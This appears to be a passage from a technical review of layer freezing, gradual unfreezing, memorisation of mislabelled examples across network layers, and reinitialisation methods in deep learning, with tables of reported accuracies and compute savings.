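A second theorem describes the lower features. Suppose the first ℓ layers of the student have trained until their mean squared error is at most ε². For any layer j among them, the mean squared difference between the student's features and the teacher's, after the best rotation, is at most about

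(α²ₗ₊₁ + ε²) / α²ⱼ

For example, let the layers' weights be 1, 0.1 and 0.01. While only the first layer trains, ε stays at around 0.1 because that layer can't express the whole answer, so the limit on its feature error is about 0.02. Once the second layer has trained too, ε can fall to around 0.01 and the limit to about 0.0002. Training the second layer therefore allows the first layer's features to become far more accurate.

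The theorem gives an upper limit, so it doesn't by itself prove that the features must have been wrong earlier. That claim is based on examples like the one above. The proof uses a modified form of gradient descent that adds layers in stages, and it covers only networks whose depth grows more slowly than log log d, where d is the number of inputs. For a million inputs, log log d is about 2.6. The case for ordinary deep networks therefore depends on experiments.

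#### The experiments

Allen-Zhu and Li trained only the first layer of AlexNet for 80 epochs, with the four convolutional layers above it frozen. The first layer's filters learned some meaningful patterns and then stopped improving. When all the layers were trained together for another 120 epochs, the filters began to improve again.

A more precise test used a 34-layer wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. They trained only the first ℓ convolutional layers, then froze some or all of those and trained the rest of the network. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for single networks:

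| First layers trained (ℓ) | All ℓ frozen | All but the top 4 frozen | All but the top 8 frozen | None frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.7 | 79.9 | – | 79.6 |
| 9 | 69.8 | 76.2 | 79.9 | 79.3 |
| 13 | 72.1 | 75.2 | 78.3 | 79.4 |
| 17 | 75.2 | 76.9 | 79.2 | 79.0 |
| 21 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.1 |

Freezing the first nine layers lowered performance by 9.5 points. Letting the upper eight of those nine continue to train removed the whole loss, even though the lowest layer stayed frozen. Freezing the first layer alone lowered performance by only 0.3 points. With 21 layers, releasing the top eight still left a loss of 1.5 points.

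The layers needed only small corrections, with an average correlation of 0.93 to 0.97 between a neuron's weights before and after. Yet these corrections changed accuracy by up to 9.5 points, so freezing a layer can hurt accuracy even when its weights are very close to their final values. This is a problem for any rule that freezes a layer because it has almost stopped changing.

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained VGG and wide ResNet networks one layer at a time, freezing each layer before starting the next. In moderately wide networks, accuracy stopped improving after the third layer. When they added layers in the same order but kept training the earlier ones, the results were almost identical to training all the layers from the start. Accuracy therefore stalled because the lower layers were frozen too early.

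In all these tests, the lower layers had trained without any layers learning above them. In Freeze Training, every layer learns from the first step, so some of the correction can happen before a layer is frozen. That may be why Raghu and colleagues saw a gain while Allen-Zhu and Li saw a large loss. Another possible reason is that CIFAR-10 is easier than CIFAR-100 and may need less correction.

### Layers frozen at random values

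Some layers can stay at their random starting values throughout training without harming the network. In *What Makes Freezing Layers in Deep Neural Networks Effective?*, Coil and Cheney (2025) investigated why this is so in fully connected networks. Their basic design had two groups of three layers, with the middle layer of each group frozen and twice as wide as its neighbours. For each design, they trained 25 networks with frozen layers and 25 of the same shape in which every layer was trained, by default without regularisation.

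These are some of their average accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Design | Training, some layers frozen | Training, all trained | Test, some layers frozen | Test, all trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 256 | 85.2 | 88.2 | 46.3 | 45.6 |
| Width 1,024 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 46.4 | 43.6 |
| Five groups of layers | 61.7 | 41.5 | 46.9 | 38.6 |
| Frozen layers at the bottom | 95.0 | 88.2 | 43.8 | 46.9 |
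| With batch normalisation | 94.3 | 94.3 | 50.8 | 51.5 |

In the first two rows, freezing lowered training accuracy and raised test accuracy, as we would expect if it reduced overfitting. The gain was larger in the wider network, which had more spare capacity. In the third row, many of the deeper networks failed to learn properly when all their layers trained, and freezing some layers made training more reliable.

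The result in the fourth row is the opposite of what the capacity argument predicts. With the random layers at the bottom, the network fitted its training images better but did worse on new ones. It overfitted despite having fewer weights to train, perhaps because the trained layers above never received good features.

Freezing did not help on MNIST and usually lowered accuracy by a few tenths of a point. Coil and Cheney also conclude that very narrow networks don't benefit, but on CIFAR-10 the difference at a width of 32 was only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.74).

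#### Why linear separability is not enough

Earlier researchers had explained the benefit with Cover's theorem, which concerns linear separability. Two classes are linearly separable if a flat boundary can divide them. Suppose class A has points at −1 and 1 on a line, and class B has a point at 0. No single cut can separate the classes. But if each point x moves to (x, x²) on a plane, a horizontal line between heights 0 and 1 separates them. According to the usual reading of the theorem, a nonlinear mapping into more dimensions tends to make classes separable, and a wide random layer provides such a mapping without training.

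Coil and Cheney measured this by fitting a simple linear classifier to the outputs of each layer. Networks with frozen layers often did have more separable features, but some results didn't fit the explanation. On CIFAR-100, freezing still helped when the frozen layers were only half as wide as their neighbours (18.1% against 17.6%), even though such layers map their input into fewer dimensions. Features even became more separable when they passed from the first trained layer into a narrower frozen one.

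They also froze randomly chosen weights throughout the network instead of whole layers. After three epochs on CIFAR-10, networks with half their weights frozen reached 42.4% accuracy, compared with 42.6% for networks with frozen layers and 41.2% for fully trained networks. The faster start therefore doesn't require a wide random layer. The main comparison also supports this, since its fully trained networks had equally wide layers and so just as many dimensions.

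Coil and Cheney suspect that freezing acts as regularisation or makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights move, though they did not measure smoothness. The results with batch normalisation support the first idea, because freezing lost its advantage when batch normalisation was already regularising the network. Results with dropout were mixed, but many of those networks trained too badly for the comparison to be informative.

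All of these networks were right only about half the time on CIFAR-10, where convolutional networks exceed 90%. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping most blocks of their ResNets at random values throughout training lowered accuracy. The benefit that Coil and Cheney found may be limited to networks that overfit badly or are hard to train.

### Gradual unfreezing

Gradual unfreezing reverses the order of Freeze Training, so the lower layers start late instead of stopping early. At first only the top block of layers trains. The block below joins after k steps, and the next one down joins every k steps after that until the whole network is training.

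Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used it to study how well networks perform on data unlike their training set. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on clean images and tested it on clean images and on copies corrupted by noise and other distortions. With the best choice of k, accuracy on corrupted images rose by 30.63 points for MNIST, 3.25 for CIFAR-10 and 1.78 for CIFAR-100.

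Those figures are the most one could gain, since picking the best k requires the results on corrupted images. Liu and Gurevych therefore also tried a rule that uses only the training run. They measured how sensitive the network's predictions were to small changes in its weights, which shifts rapidly at first and then levels off, and chose k to match the levelling off. This produced smaller gains:

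| Training images | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, unfreezing | Corrupted, ordinary training | Corrupted, unfreezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.06 | 98.91 | 33.36 | 54.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.32 | 93.02 | 72.36 | 73.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.07 | 70.78 | 45.10 | 45.82 |

The large MNIST gain should be read with caution because the spread between runs was more than 10 points. When Liu and Gurevych cut the learning rate to a tenth, the largest possible gain also fell from 30.63 points to 4.06, so freezing may have helped partly by compensating for a learning rate that was too high.

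The number of steps between blocks joining training, k, mattered in every experiment. Even a one-step delay gave some benefit, but long delays hurt. On the CIFAR datasets, accuracy on clean images fell quickly once k passed about 800 to 1,000 steps, even while accuracy on corrupted images was still rising.

The method also helped networks that started from pre-trained weights. A vision transformer trained on one style of picture, such as sketches, and tested on others improved from 35.34% to 37.86%. For a multilingual language model trained to answer questions in English, the method raised the score on questions in other languages from 68.72 to 70.70 and the score on English questions from 82.96 to 83.77.

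Freezing the lower layers of a pre-trained network plausibly helps by protecting their useful features until the new output layer has learned something. The output layer starts from random weights, so its first error signals are poor and could spoil those features. This explanation doesn't apply to a network trained from scratch, which has no such features to protect. Liu and Gurevych found that gradual unfreezing made the gradient from each small batch more similar to the gradient over the whole training set during the early steps. They suggest that this kept the network from learning peculiarities of single batches, though they did not show that it caused the improvement.

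### Early or late, lower or upper

Freeze Training stops training lower layers early and upper layers late, so its results can't show whether the benefit comes from which layers are frozen or when. Other experiments vary one of these more or less separately, although they use very different networks.

Freezing a layer briefly at the start of training can have lasting effects, but their direction is hard to predict. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer in which one layer stayed frozen for the first 1,000 steps. Without freezing, the network learned a hard addition task after 19,500 steps. Freezing the upper layer increased this to 33,500 steps, while freezing the lower layer reduced it to 11,500. From another random start, however, freezing either layer delayed learning the task.

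Holding back the upper layers early in training can also help. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) trained language models with 270 million weights and temporarily slowed updates to the weights that determine where attention goes, but only in the upper half of the layers. Averaged over three pairs of runs, the models matched the final loss of ordinary training after 2.17 billion of the planned 2.5 billion tokens. Slowing updates to the whole model by half made the result worse, so the gain came from choosing particular weights. The benefit was small in models with a different type of feed-forward layer.

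In the experiments described earlier, permanently freezing upper layers stalled the training of a very deep network, but Lan and colleagues' small ResNet did better with its last layer frozen.

The first layer of a language model is the embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that the effect of freezing the embedding throughout training depended on the parametrisation, the rule that sets starting weights and learning rates for models of different widths. With a rule called μP, freezing made training unstable and raised the loss at every width, though by less in wider models. With the standard rule, freezing did modest harm, and none in the widest models.

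Lower layers may need to change again when the training data or the task changes. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) took a 22-layer French language model that had learned to fill in hidden words and trained it further on medical texts. Its average score on eight medical tasks, with nine random seeds for each task, was 2.8 points higher when it spent most of this training predicting the next word and then returned briefly to filling in hidden ones.

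Touchent and de la Clergerie then repeated the detour with some layers frozen. Freezing the lowest eight removed the whole benefit, while freezing the middle seven preserved it. They did not try freezing the top seven. The lower layers had presumably settled during the original training, but they still had to change for the detour to help. *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (2026) likewise reports that which layers are frozen strongly affects the outcome when a language model trains further on new text.

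Temporarily freezing the lower layers can preserve what they have learned. In *Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling for Language Model Pretraining* (2025), a language model grows during training, and the existing layers stay frozen while each new set of layers begins training. At the end, the model's perplexity on the text from its first stage was 24.50. Without the freezing phase, it was 30.84, worse than the 26.96 of a model trained the ordinary way. Average scores on other tests also fell without freezing, although a few improved.

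These experiments support short freezes that protect trained layers from untrained ones. They give much less support to permanently freezing much of the lower network before the upper layers have learned their part of the task. The main exception is the lowest layer of an image network, which Yosinski's and Allen-Zhu's teams both found could stop training with little or no loss in performance.

### How to test freezing fairly

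A fair test has to separate the effect of freezing from the effects of a shorter run, a lower learning rate and weak regularisation. Comparing a frozen run with an ordinary run of the same number of steps shows how freezing affects accuracy, but doesn't account for the computation saved. If a frozen run of 100 epochs uses as much computation as 80 ordinary epochs, it should also be compared with an ordinary run of 80 epochs whose learning rate falls to its final value by epoch 80. If that shorter run is just as accurate, freezing has no advantage over training for fewer epochs.

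Another control should lower the learning rate without freezing anything. In a ten-layer network under Freeze Training, the layers train for between 10% and 100% of the run, or 55% on average. If the layers are the same size, the matching control trains all of them for the whole run at 55% of the usual learning rate. Vysyaraju and colleagues used this kind of control for slowed layers, and the results differed between networks. After 100 epochs, slowing only some layers beat slowing all of them by 6.4 points in ConvNeXt, but was 0.9 points worse in GoogLeNet.

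Regularisation and learning rate both need tuning, with the same number of attempts for the frozen and the ordinary network, because freezing can change which settings work best. In the experiments on embeddings, it changed the best learning rate. Without tuning, a comparison can favour the wrong network. In ConvNeXt, slowing some layers scored 3.4 points higher than an untuned network after 100 epochs, but 2.4 points lower than a tuned one. The settings have to be chosen using validation images, not test images.

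Several runs from different random starts are essential because the differences between frozen and ordinary training are small. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The difference between one frozen run and one ordinary run then has a standard deviation of about 0.42 points, so a gain of 0.4, like the one MosaicML saw on CIFAR-100, could easily be luck. With ten runs of each kind, the standard deviation of the average difference falls to about 0.13 points. Starting each frozen run and a matching ordinary run from the same checkpoint 0 can reduce it further.

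A test of whether the order of settling matters should include schedules that freeze the same number of weights in a different order, such as from the top down or at random. It should also freeze the same group of layers at different times, such as after 10%, 50% and 90% of training. If a random order does as well as the bottom-up one, the benefit comes from training fewer weights and has little to do with lower layers settling first.

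A small or noisy experiment can miss a real loss, so finding no significant difference is not enough to show that freezing does no harm. Vysyaraju and colleagues decided beforehand to treat differences of less than 1.53 points as negligible, a margin they based on how much fifteen repeats of one training run varied. They then checked whether the whole range of plausible differences lay inside that margin. For freezing, the margin would probably have to be smaller, because many of the reported losses are well under one point.

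## Which layers hold memorised examples, and what resetting them does

Freezing a layer limits what that layer can memorise, but does little to reduce overfitting if other layers do the memorising. To find out which layers memorise, researchers give some training images wrong labels. A network can recognise a cat by a general rule, but it has to memorise a cat picture labelled "truck". The researchers train the network until it reproduces most of the wrong labels, then look for the layers that make this possible.

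The stated noise level can mean different things. Some teams replace each selected label with a wrong class. Others redraw it at random from all the classes, so a few labels stay correct. With ten classes, redrawing 80% of the labels changes only about 72% of all labels.

Networks usually start memorising wrong labels late. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) studied fully connected networks trained with label noise of 20% to 80%. After five epochs, the networks predicted the true class for 83% to 96% of the mislabelled examples and the wrong training label for at most 3%. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12. By epoch 200, the networks reproduced 96% to 98% of the wrong labels.

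Networks can also fit wrong labels before correct ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports this in networks learning arithmetic when every training step used the whole training set. A three-layer network trained on MNIST behaved similarly.

### Rewinding the upper layers

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, concluded that memorisation happens mainly in the upper layers. Their main example is a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-100 with half the labels randomly reassigned. They trained it for up to 1,000 epochs without weight decay or other regularisation.

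They measured how well each layer's activations separate the classes, using a score called manifold capacity. Suppose we assign each of P classes at random to one of two sides. The score is P/N, where N is the number of dimensions at which a flat boundary can separate the two sides for about half of the possible assignments. They used 100 classes with 50 images each. If the images in a class had nothing in common, the boundary would have to separate 5,000 unrelated points, which takes about 2,500 dimensions and gives a score of 0.04. Classes whose images lie close together need fewer dimensions and score higher.

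Stephenson and colleagues scored how easily the mislabelled images could be separated at each layer, grouping them once by true class and once by wrong label. At the epoch with the best test accuracy, the true classes became easier to separate from layer to layer, even though the network was training on the wrong labels. The score for the wrong labels stayed near 0.04 in every layer. By the end of training, the lower layers had hardly changed, but in the last few layers the score for the wrong labels had risen sharply and the score for the true classes had fallen.

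If the upper layers memorise examples, restoring their earlier weights should undo it. The team tested this with Zhang and colleagues' checkpoint swap, rewinding one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier epoch. Rewinding only the last convolutional layer brought test accuracy to more than 90% of the best checkpoint's in the run. The three fully connected layers above it kept their final weights, so they could still classify well when given better features.

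In the same experiment, the lower layers' activations settled first, as in other studies, but the rewinding test suggested that their weights took longer to stabilise than those of the upper layers.

Small gradients don't explain why the lower layers memorised so little, because the gradients there stayed large until well after memorisation. Stephenson and colleagues do offer an explanation for why memorising starts late. For a weight that connects feature β to class α in the output layer, the part of the gradient that depends on the labels is

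−⟨P(α|x) · (φ(x) − φ̄)⟩

Here φ(x) is the strength of the feature in image x, φ̄ is its average over all images, P(α|x) is 1 if the training label is α and 0 otherwise, and ⟨ ⟩ is the average over the training set. If correctly labelled cats have a stronger whisker feature than the average image, their terms add up, and the weight from whiskers to "cat" grows. Images labelled "cat" at random have a mean whisker strength close to φ̄, so their terms roughly cancel. The correct labels therefore determine the direction of learning at the start of training.

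This explains when memorisation happens but not where in the network. It also can't hold in every setting, because the derivation assumes gradient descent on the whole training set, and the arithmetic networks were trained that way yet fitted their wrong labels first.

### A few neurons in many layers

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, reached a different conclusion. They assigned wrong labels to 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They trained 9-layer and 50-layer ResNets and a small vision transformer, each for 50 epochs.

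They first separated the gradient of the mislabelled images from that of the correctly labelled ones. In every layer of the 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the mislabelled tenth of the images contributed about as much gradient as the other nine-tenths together. The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions while the network was memorising, with a cosine similarity mostly below −0.75, so fitting the wrong labels worked against fitting the correct ones in every layer.

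Next they rewound single layers to earlier checkpoints and measured accuracy on the mislabelled images, counting the wrong label as correct. Rewinding the upper layers made little difference to this accuracy. Before epoch 30 the network reproduced fewer than 20% of the wrong labels, yet the finished network still reproduced them when they rewound a single layer to a checkpoint from before that epoch. Some layers mattered, but their position in the network varied between architectures, and they were largely the same layers the network needed for correctly labelled images.

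In a third test, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to checkpoint 0, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network still reproduced nearly all of the wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to produce them.

A failure in this test proves much less, because the retrained layer may have found a different solution. One layer of the MNIST network recovered more than 70% of the wrong labels at one point during retraining, but fewer than 10% by the end.

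These tests show that no single upper layer is necessary for memorisation. Memorisation could still depend on several upper layers together, with others able to compensate when one is lost.

The team then switched off individual neurons, or whole channels in convolutional layers. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images, they repeatedly removed the most important one until the network's answer changed. This took an average of 5.1 removals for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The removed neurons were spread over many layers, with a similar distribution for both kinds of image.

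They interpret this as memorisation by a handful of neurons. It could also mean that memorised answers are fragile. A mislabelled cat image still resembles thousands of correctly labelled ones, so a small disturbance may be enough to make the network classify it as a cat, even if many neurons helped produce the wrong answer.

Maini and colleagues also designed a way to control where memorisation happens, which they call example-tied dropout. Some neurons in each layer are always active. Each training image also has a small set of neurons that switch on only when the network trains on that image. After training, all the image-specific neurons are switched off for good. These are the accuracies before and after that step, in per cent:

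| Images | Correctly labelled | Mislabelled | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 99.3 → 3.1 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 → 99.2 | 100 → 0.1 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| SVHN | 99.9 → 95.8 | 99.6 → 1.4 | 89.5 → 89.6 |

Most of the correctly labelled images that the network no longer classified correctly were ambiguous or unusual, or turned out to have wrong labels in the original dataset. A network trained using ordinary dropout with a comparable share of active neurons still memorised 99.5% of the wrong labels.

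The method shows that training can confine memorisation to chosen neurons, but not that standard training does so. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports that standard training of language models leads the same components to support both memorisation and generalisation, which makes it hard to remove one without damaging the other.

### Joining a clean network to a noisy one

Rewinding mixes layers from two stages of the same training run, while model stitching mixes layers from two separately trained networks. Researchers join the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of the other with a small new layer that matches up their neurons, and train only that layer. In convolutional networks, the new layer can be a 1 by 1 convolution.

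*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) showed that pairs of networks trained the same way on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights could be joined at any layer with almost no loss of accuracy. With this as the baseline, a failed join between two other networks is unlikely to be due to their random starting weights.

*Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching* (Gupta, Saha and Rai, 2026) compared networks trained on partly wrong labels with networks trained on correct ones. The experiments used a small convolutional network and ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and varied the proportion of wrong labels.

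Cleaning the lower layers of a noisy network to remove the effects of the wrong labels drastically reduced memorisation and improved generalisation. It also made the upper layers work more like those of the clean network. Cleaning the layers up to a certain depth was enough for the network to generalise about as well as one trained without noise. A network with noisy lower layers and clean upper ones could not memorise perfectly. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the lower layers are as important as the upper ones for generalisation, but that the upper layers have the dominant role in memorisation.

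The result for clean lower layers could occur even if the upper layers store the memorised examples, because the upper layers depend on the features they receive from the lower ones. Suppose an upper layer detects one mislabelled picture of a cat from a faint combination of edges in a corner. Clean lower layers may not pass that combination on, in which case the upper layer no longer detects the picture, even though it still contains the rule that attaches the label "truck" to it.

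Successfully stitching two networks together shows that the upper layers can use what they receive, but not that the networks have learned the same things. Smith and Marcu (2024), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, built models that make the same predictions but represent very different information. The layer added to join them can also learn part of the task itself.

### How far the findings agree

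Much of the evidence is consistent with the idea that lower layers supply the details that distinguish one picture from another, while several upper layers together attach wrong labels to particular pictures. This would explain why the wrong labels become separable only in the last few layers of Stephenson's networks, why Maini's team could replace most single layers without losing the memorised labels, and why Gupta's team could reduce memorisation by changing the lower layers. *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* also reports that upper layers are much more sensitive to wrong labels than lower ones, and argues that a single stopping point for the whole network is therefore a poor compromise.

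The rewinding results are harder to reconcile. Stephenson's team recovered most of the lost generalisation by rewinding one upper layer, while Maini's team found that rewinding upper layers hardly affected the memorised labels. Part of the difference may be that Stephenson's main result is accuracy on test images, while Maini's is accuracy on the mislabelled training images. Rewinding a layer could improve test accuracy without erasing the memorised labels.

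The tasks also differed greatly. Stephenson's network had to fit random labels for about 25,000 images in 100 classes, and it trained for up to 1,000 epochs. Maini's CIFAR-10 networks had to fit random labels for 5,000 images in ten classes, in 50 epochs. Fitting more random labels might force an upper layer to reorganise its features for every image, whereas fitting fewer might need only small adjustments in many places. Shortcut connections can't explain the whole difference, because Stephenson and colleagues report similar trends in a ResNet-18. The obvious next step is to train one architecture at both noise levels, rewind each layer, and record both kinds of accuracy.

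### Generalisation hidden inside memorising networks

A network that has memorised wrong labels performs badly on test images, but its layers may still contain the information needed to do better. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for this information by classifying test images from the activations of a single layer, ignoring the layers above it.

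One method classifies test images using a layer's activations instead of the network's output. For each class, it takes the training images with that label, right or wrong, and finds the main directions in which the layer's activations vary. It then assigns each test image to the class whose directions make the smallest angle with the image's activations. With 80% of the labels redrawn, a fully connected network on MNIST had a test accuracy of 34%, while the method exceeded 80% on the network's later layers. For a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, the figures were about 25% and 75%. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, with noise levels from 20% to 80%, the method was more accurate than the network's own output on at least one layer in every case except a ResNet-18 at 20% noise.

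This is possible because the true class is still the most common under each label. With ten equally large classes and 80% of the labels redrawn at random, 28% of the images labelled "cat" are cats, and each of the other nine classes supplies 8%. A method that summarises the whole group picks up what the cats have in common, while a network trained to fit every image separately also has to learn the mislabelled ones.

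In a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026), the hidden ability tended to be strongest in the layers with the most outputs, whatever their depth. The method also did much better than chance on untrained networks. At high noise levels, some early layers of an untrained ResNet-18 gave better results than the trained network did at its best epoch. Some of the hidden generalisation therefore comes from the classification method and the images, not from what the layers learned.

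Changing the network gives stronger evidence. Ketha and Ramaswamy calculated one main direction per class from the last hidden layer, used these directions as the new weights of the output layer, and set its biases to zero. They changed no other layer and did no further training. Late in training, this improved test accuracy in most of their networks. The last hidden layer still separated the true classes well, and the output weights caused much of the loss in test accuracy.

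ResNet-18 was again an exception. None of the methods tried on its later layers did better than the network itself, so new output weights couldn't help. In Stephenson's VGG, rewinding the last convolutional layer made the fully connected layers work well again, so the damage was below them. The depth at which memorised labels override the general features therefore seems to vary between networks.

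### Resetting the upper layers in stages

If memorisation happens mostly in the upper layers, resetting those layers periodically during training might erase memorised examples while the lower layers keep their general features. *The Impact of Reinitialization on Generalization in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alabdulmohsin, Maennel and Keysers, 2021) develops a method based on this idea. Unlike the reset test on a finished network, the method uses fresh random weights and continues training after each reset.

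They divide the network into K blocks and start with k = 1:

1. Scale the weights of blocks 1 to k back to the overall size they had before training.
2. Measure the mean μ and standard deviation σ of block k's outputs on a sample of images, and insert a step after the block that turns each output x into (x − μ)/σ.
3. Give every layer above block k fresh random weights.
4. Train the whole network until it converges, including the blocks it kept.

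They carry out these steps N times for each block before moving up to the next. The lowest block therefore learns in every round, while the top layers repeatedly start again.

Resetting the upper layers in stages during training improved test accuracy on an artificial task. Each example had 128 numbers, of which three encoded one of eight classes and the other 125 were noise. A small fully connected network trained on 256 examples reached 100% training accuracy with or without resets. For the same number of steps, its test accuracy was 50.7% with ordinary training and 72.3% with staged resets. Resetting a random subset of the weights did about as well (72.9%), so the gain did not depend on choosing the upper layers.

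Rescaling the weights could also improve accuracy without any resets. In a version of the experiment with a weaker signal and moderate weight decay, ordinary training reached 54% accuracy, staged resets reached 85%, and rescaling alone reached 89%. On natural images, however, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues report that rescaling alone usually brings only a modest gain.

They also tested five kinds of reset on twelve image datasets with four convolutional architectures. Staged resets did best overall, and no other method significantly outperformed them in any architecture. The benefit was mainly on small datasets, and large ones showed none. Networks trained without resets often had low accuracy, reaching only 15% to 30% on Oxford-IIIT, which has 3,680 training photographs of cats and dogs in 37 classes. All combinations used the same learning rate and other main settings, so better tuning might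 have achieved as much as the resets.

The researchers found that staged resets made the networks more confident in their correct answers on training examples and less sensitive to noise in their weights. They suggest that the resets also discourage memorisation in the upper layers, but they base this on earlier studies of where networks memorise and did not measure the effect.

### Resets with tuned regularisation and with wrong labels

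Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, trained more than 15,000 models to find out whether resets add anything to well-tuned training. They compared staged resets with Shrink & Perturb, which partly resets every layer at once:

θ ← λθ + γθ′

Here θ is a trained weight, θ′ is a fresh random one, and λ and γ are numbers between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, a trained weight of 0.50 and a random one of 0.10 give a new weight of 0.21. Training runs in equal stages with one such update between consecutive stages, so 200 epochs in ten stages means an update every 20 epochs. The total number of epochs is the same as in ordinary training.

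Some versions add self-distillation, in which the network also learns to match the class probabilities it gave at the end of the previous stage. These are the test accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, in per cent:

| Method | No regularisation | Full regularisation | Full, 20% noise | Full, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.5 | 77.9 | 66.2 | 58.6 |
| Staged resets | 61.0 | 77.5 | 70.4 | 65.5 |
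| Staged resets with distillation | 62.5 | 77.3 | 72.9 | 67.2 |
| Shrink & Perturb | 63.1 | 77.5 | 69.7 | 64.0 |
| Shrink & Perturb with distillation | 63.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 66.6 |

"Full regularisation" means altered copies of the training images, a falling learning rate and weight decay, all carefully tuned. With correct labels, resets raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points without these techniques, but didn't help when they were used. On ImageNet, Shrink & Perturb raised accuracy from 59.1% to 63.7% without the altered copies, but lowered it from 70.8% to 69.7% with them. Zaidi and colleagues suspect that resets and regularisation overlap partly because Shrink & Perturb and weight decay both keep the weights small. Resets did make the results less sensitive to the learning rate and weight decay, which is useful when there is no time to tune them.

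The result changed when some labels were wrong. With 40% label noise, staged resets gained 6.9 points over fully regularised ordinary training. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Shrink & Perturb raised accuracy from 29.3% to 42.2% at the same noise level, and distillation raised it to 45.7%. Stopping ordinary training at a better moment doesn't explain the gain, because all the methods kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, and tuning the length of ordinary training did not close the gap.

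Zaidi and colleagues suggest that resets help because each one returns the network part of the way to the early phase of training, when it learns mostly from correct labels, so it has less opportunity to fit the wrong ones. They did not test this explanation.

The results are weak evidence about which layers hold the memorised examples. Shrink & Perturb treats all layers alike, yet it gave most of the benefit of staged resets. Without distillation, staged resets beat it by 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 at 40% noise and by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10, but they also rescale the lower blocks and add normalisation steps. A fairer test of the upper layers' role would keep those extra steps but reset the lower blocks and leave the upper ones trained.

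## Choosing which layers to freeze and when

Freezing a layer is worthwhile only if it saves enough computation to justify its effect on accuracy. In each layer, the backward pass calculates the gradient for the layer's weights and the error that the layer below needs. Freezing a layer always removes the gradient calculation, but it removes the error calculation only if every layer below is frozen too.

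Suppose a network has ten equal layers, numbered from the bottom. In each training step, a layer's forward pass takes 1 unit of compute. Its backward pass takes 2, one for the weight gradient and one for the error it passes down. A step with no layers frozen therefore takes 30 units.

| Frozen layers | Cost of a step | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 7% |
| 5 | 29 | 3% |
| 1 to 5 | 20 | 33% |
| 4 to 8 | 25 | 17% |
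| 6 to 10 | 25 | 17% |

Freezing consecutive layers starting from the input saves twice as many steps in the backward pass as freezing the same number of consecutive layers higher up. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) proves that freezing the lowest k of L layers reduces the backward pass from 2L steps to 2(L − k). Many systems therefore freeze layers from the input up, without gaps. For example, the method in *Layer Freezing & Data Sieving* (2022) freezes a layer only after freezing all the layers below it.

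Suppose layer i stops training after i/10 of the run, as in Freeze Training. The lowest layer is frozen for 90% of the run, the next for 80%, and so on, which is equivalent to freezing 4.5 layers for the whole run. Skipping the backward pass for these layers, at 2 units each, saves 9 of the 30 units, or 30%. If the program also stores and reuses the frozen layers' outputs, it skips their forward pass too, and the saving rises to 13.5 units, or 45%.

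Those savings require freezing the lowest layer after a tenth of the run. If it instead trains for half the run, and the other layers freeze at even intervals from then until the end, the saving without stored outputs is only 17%.

### Fixed schedules and falling learning rates

The simplest method sets in advance when each layer stops training. It needs no measurements, but a schedule that suits one network may not suit another. MosaicML recommends training the whole network for at least the first 10% of the run, but concludes in its documentation that there is no evidence that freezing improves the trade-off between speed and quality.

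Brock, Lim and colleagues (2017), in *FreezeOut*, lowered each layer's learning rate smoothly to zero before freezing it:

αᵢ(t) = ½ · αᵢ(0) · (1 + cos(πt / tᵢ))

Here t is the share of the run completed and tᵢ is the point at which layer i freezes. A layer that starts at a learning rate of 0.1 and freezes halfway through the run has a rate of 0.05 after a quarter of the run. Each layer therefore takes small steps just before it freezes. In one variant, the starting rate is divided by tᵢ, so layers that freeze early take larger steps to make up for their shorter training.

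The results, now nearly a decade old, varied with the architecture. On DenseNets, the method cut training time by up to 20% but raised the test error by up to 3% in relative terms. On wide ResNets, it cut training time by 20% without losing accuracy, and on VGG it did not help. Brock and colleagues suspect that shortcut connections help the method. Because 100 epochs with freezing took about as long as 80 without it, they also compared the wide ResNets with networks trained normally for fewer epochs. The networks trained with freezing compared well, and were even more accurate than networks trained normally for the same number of epochs.

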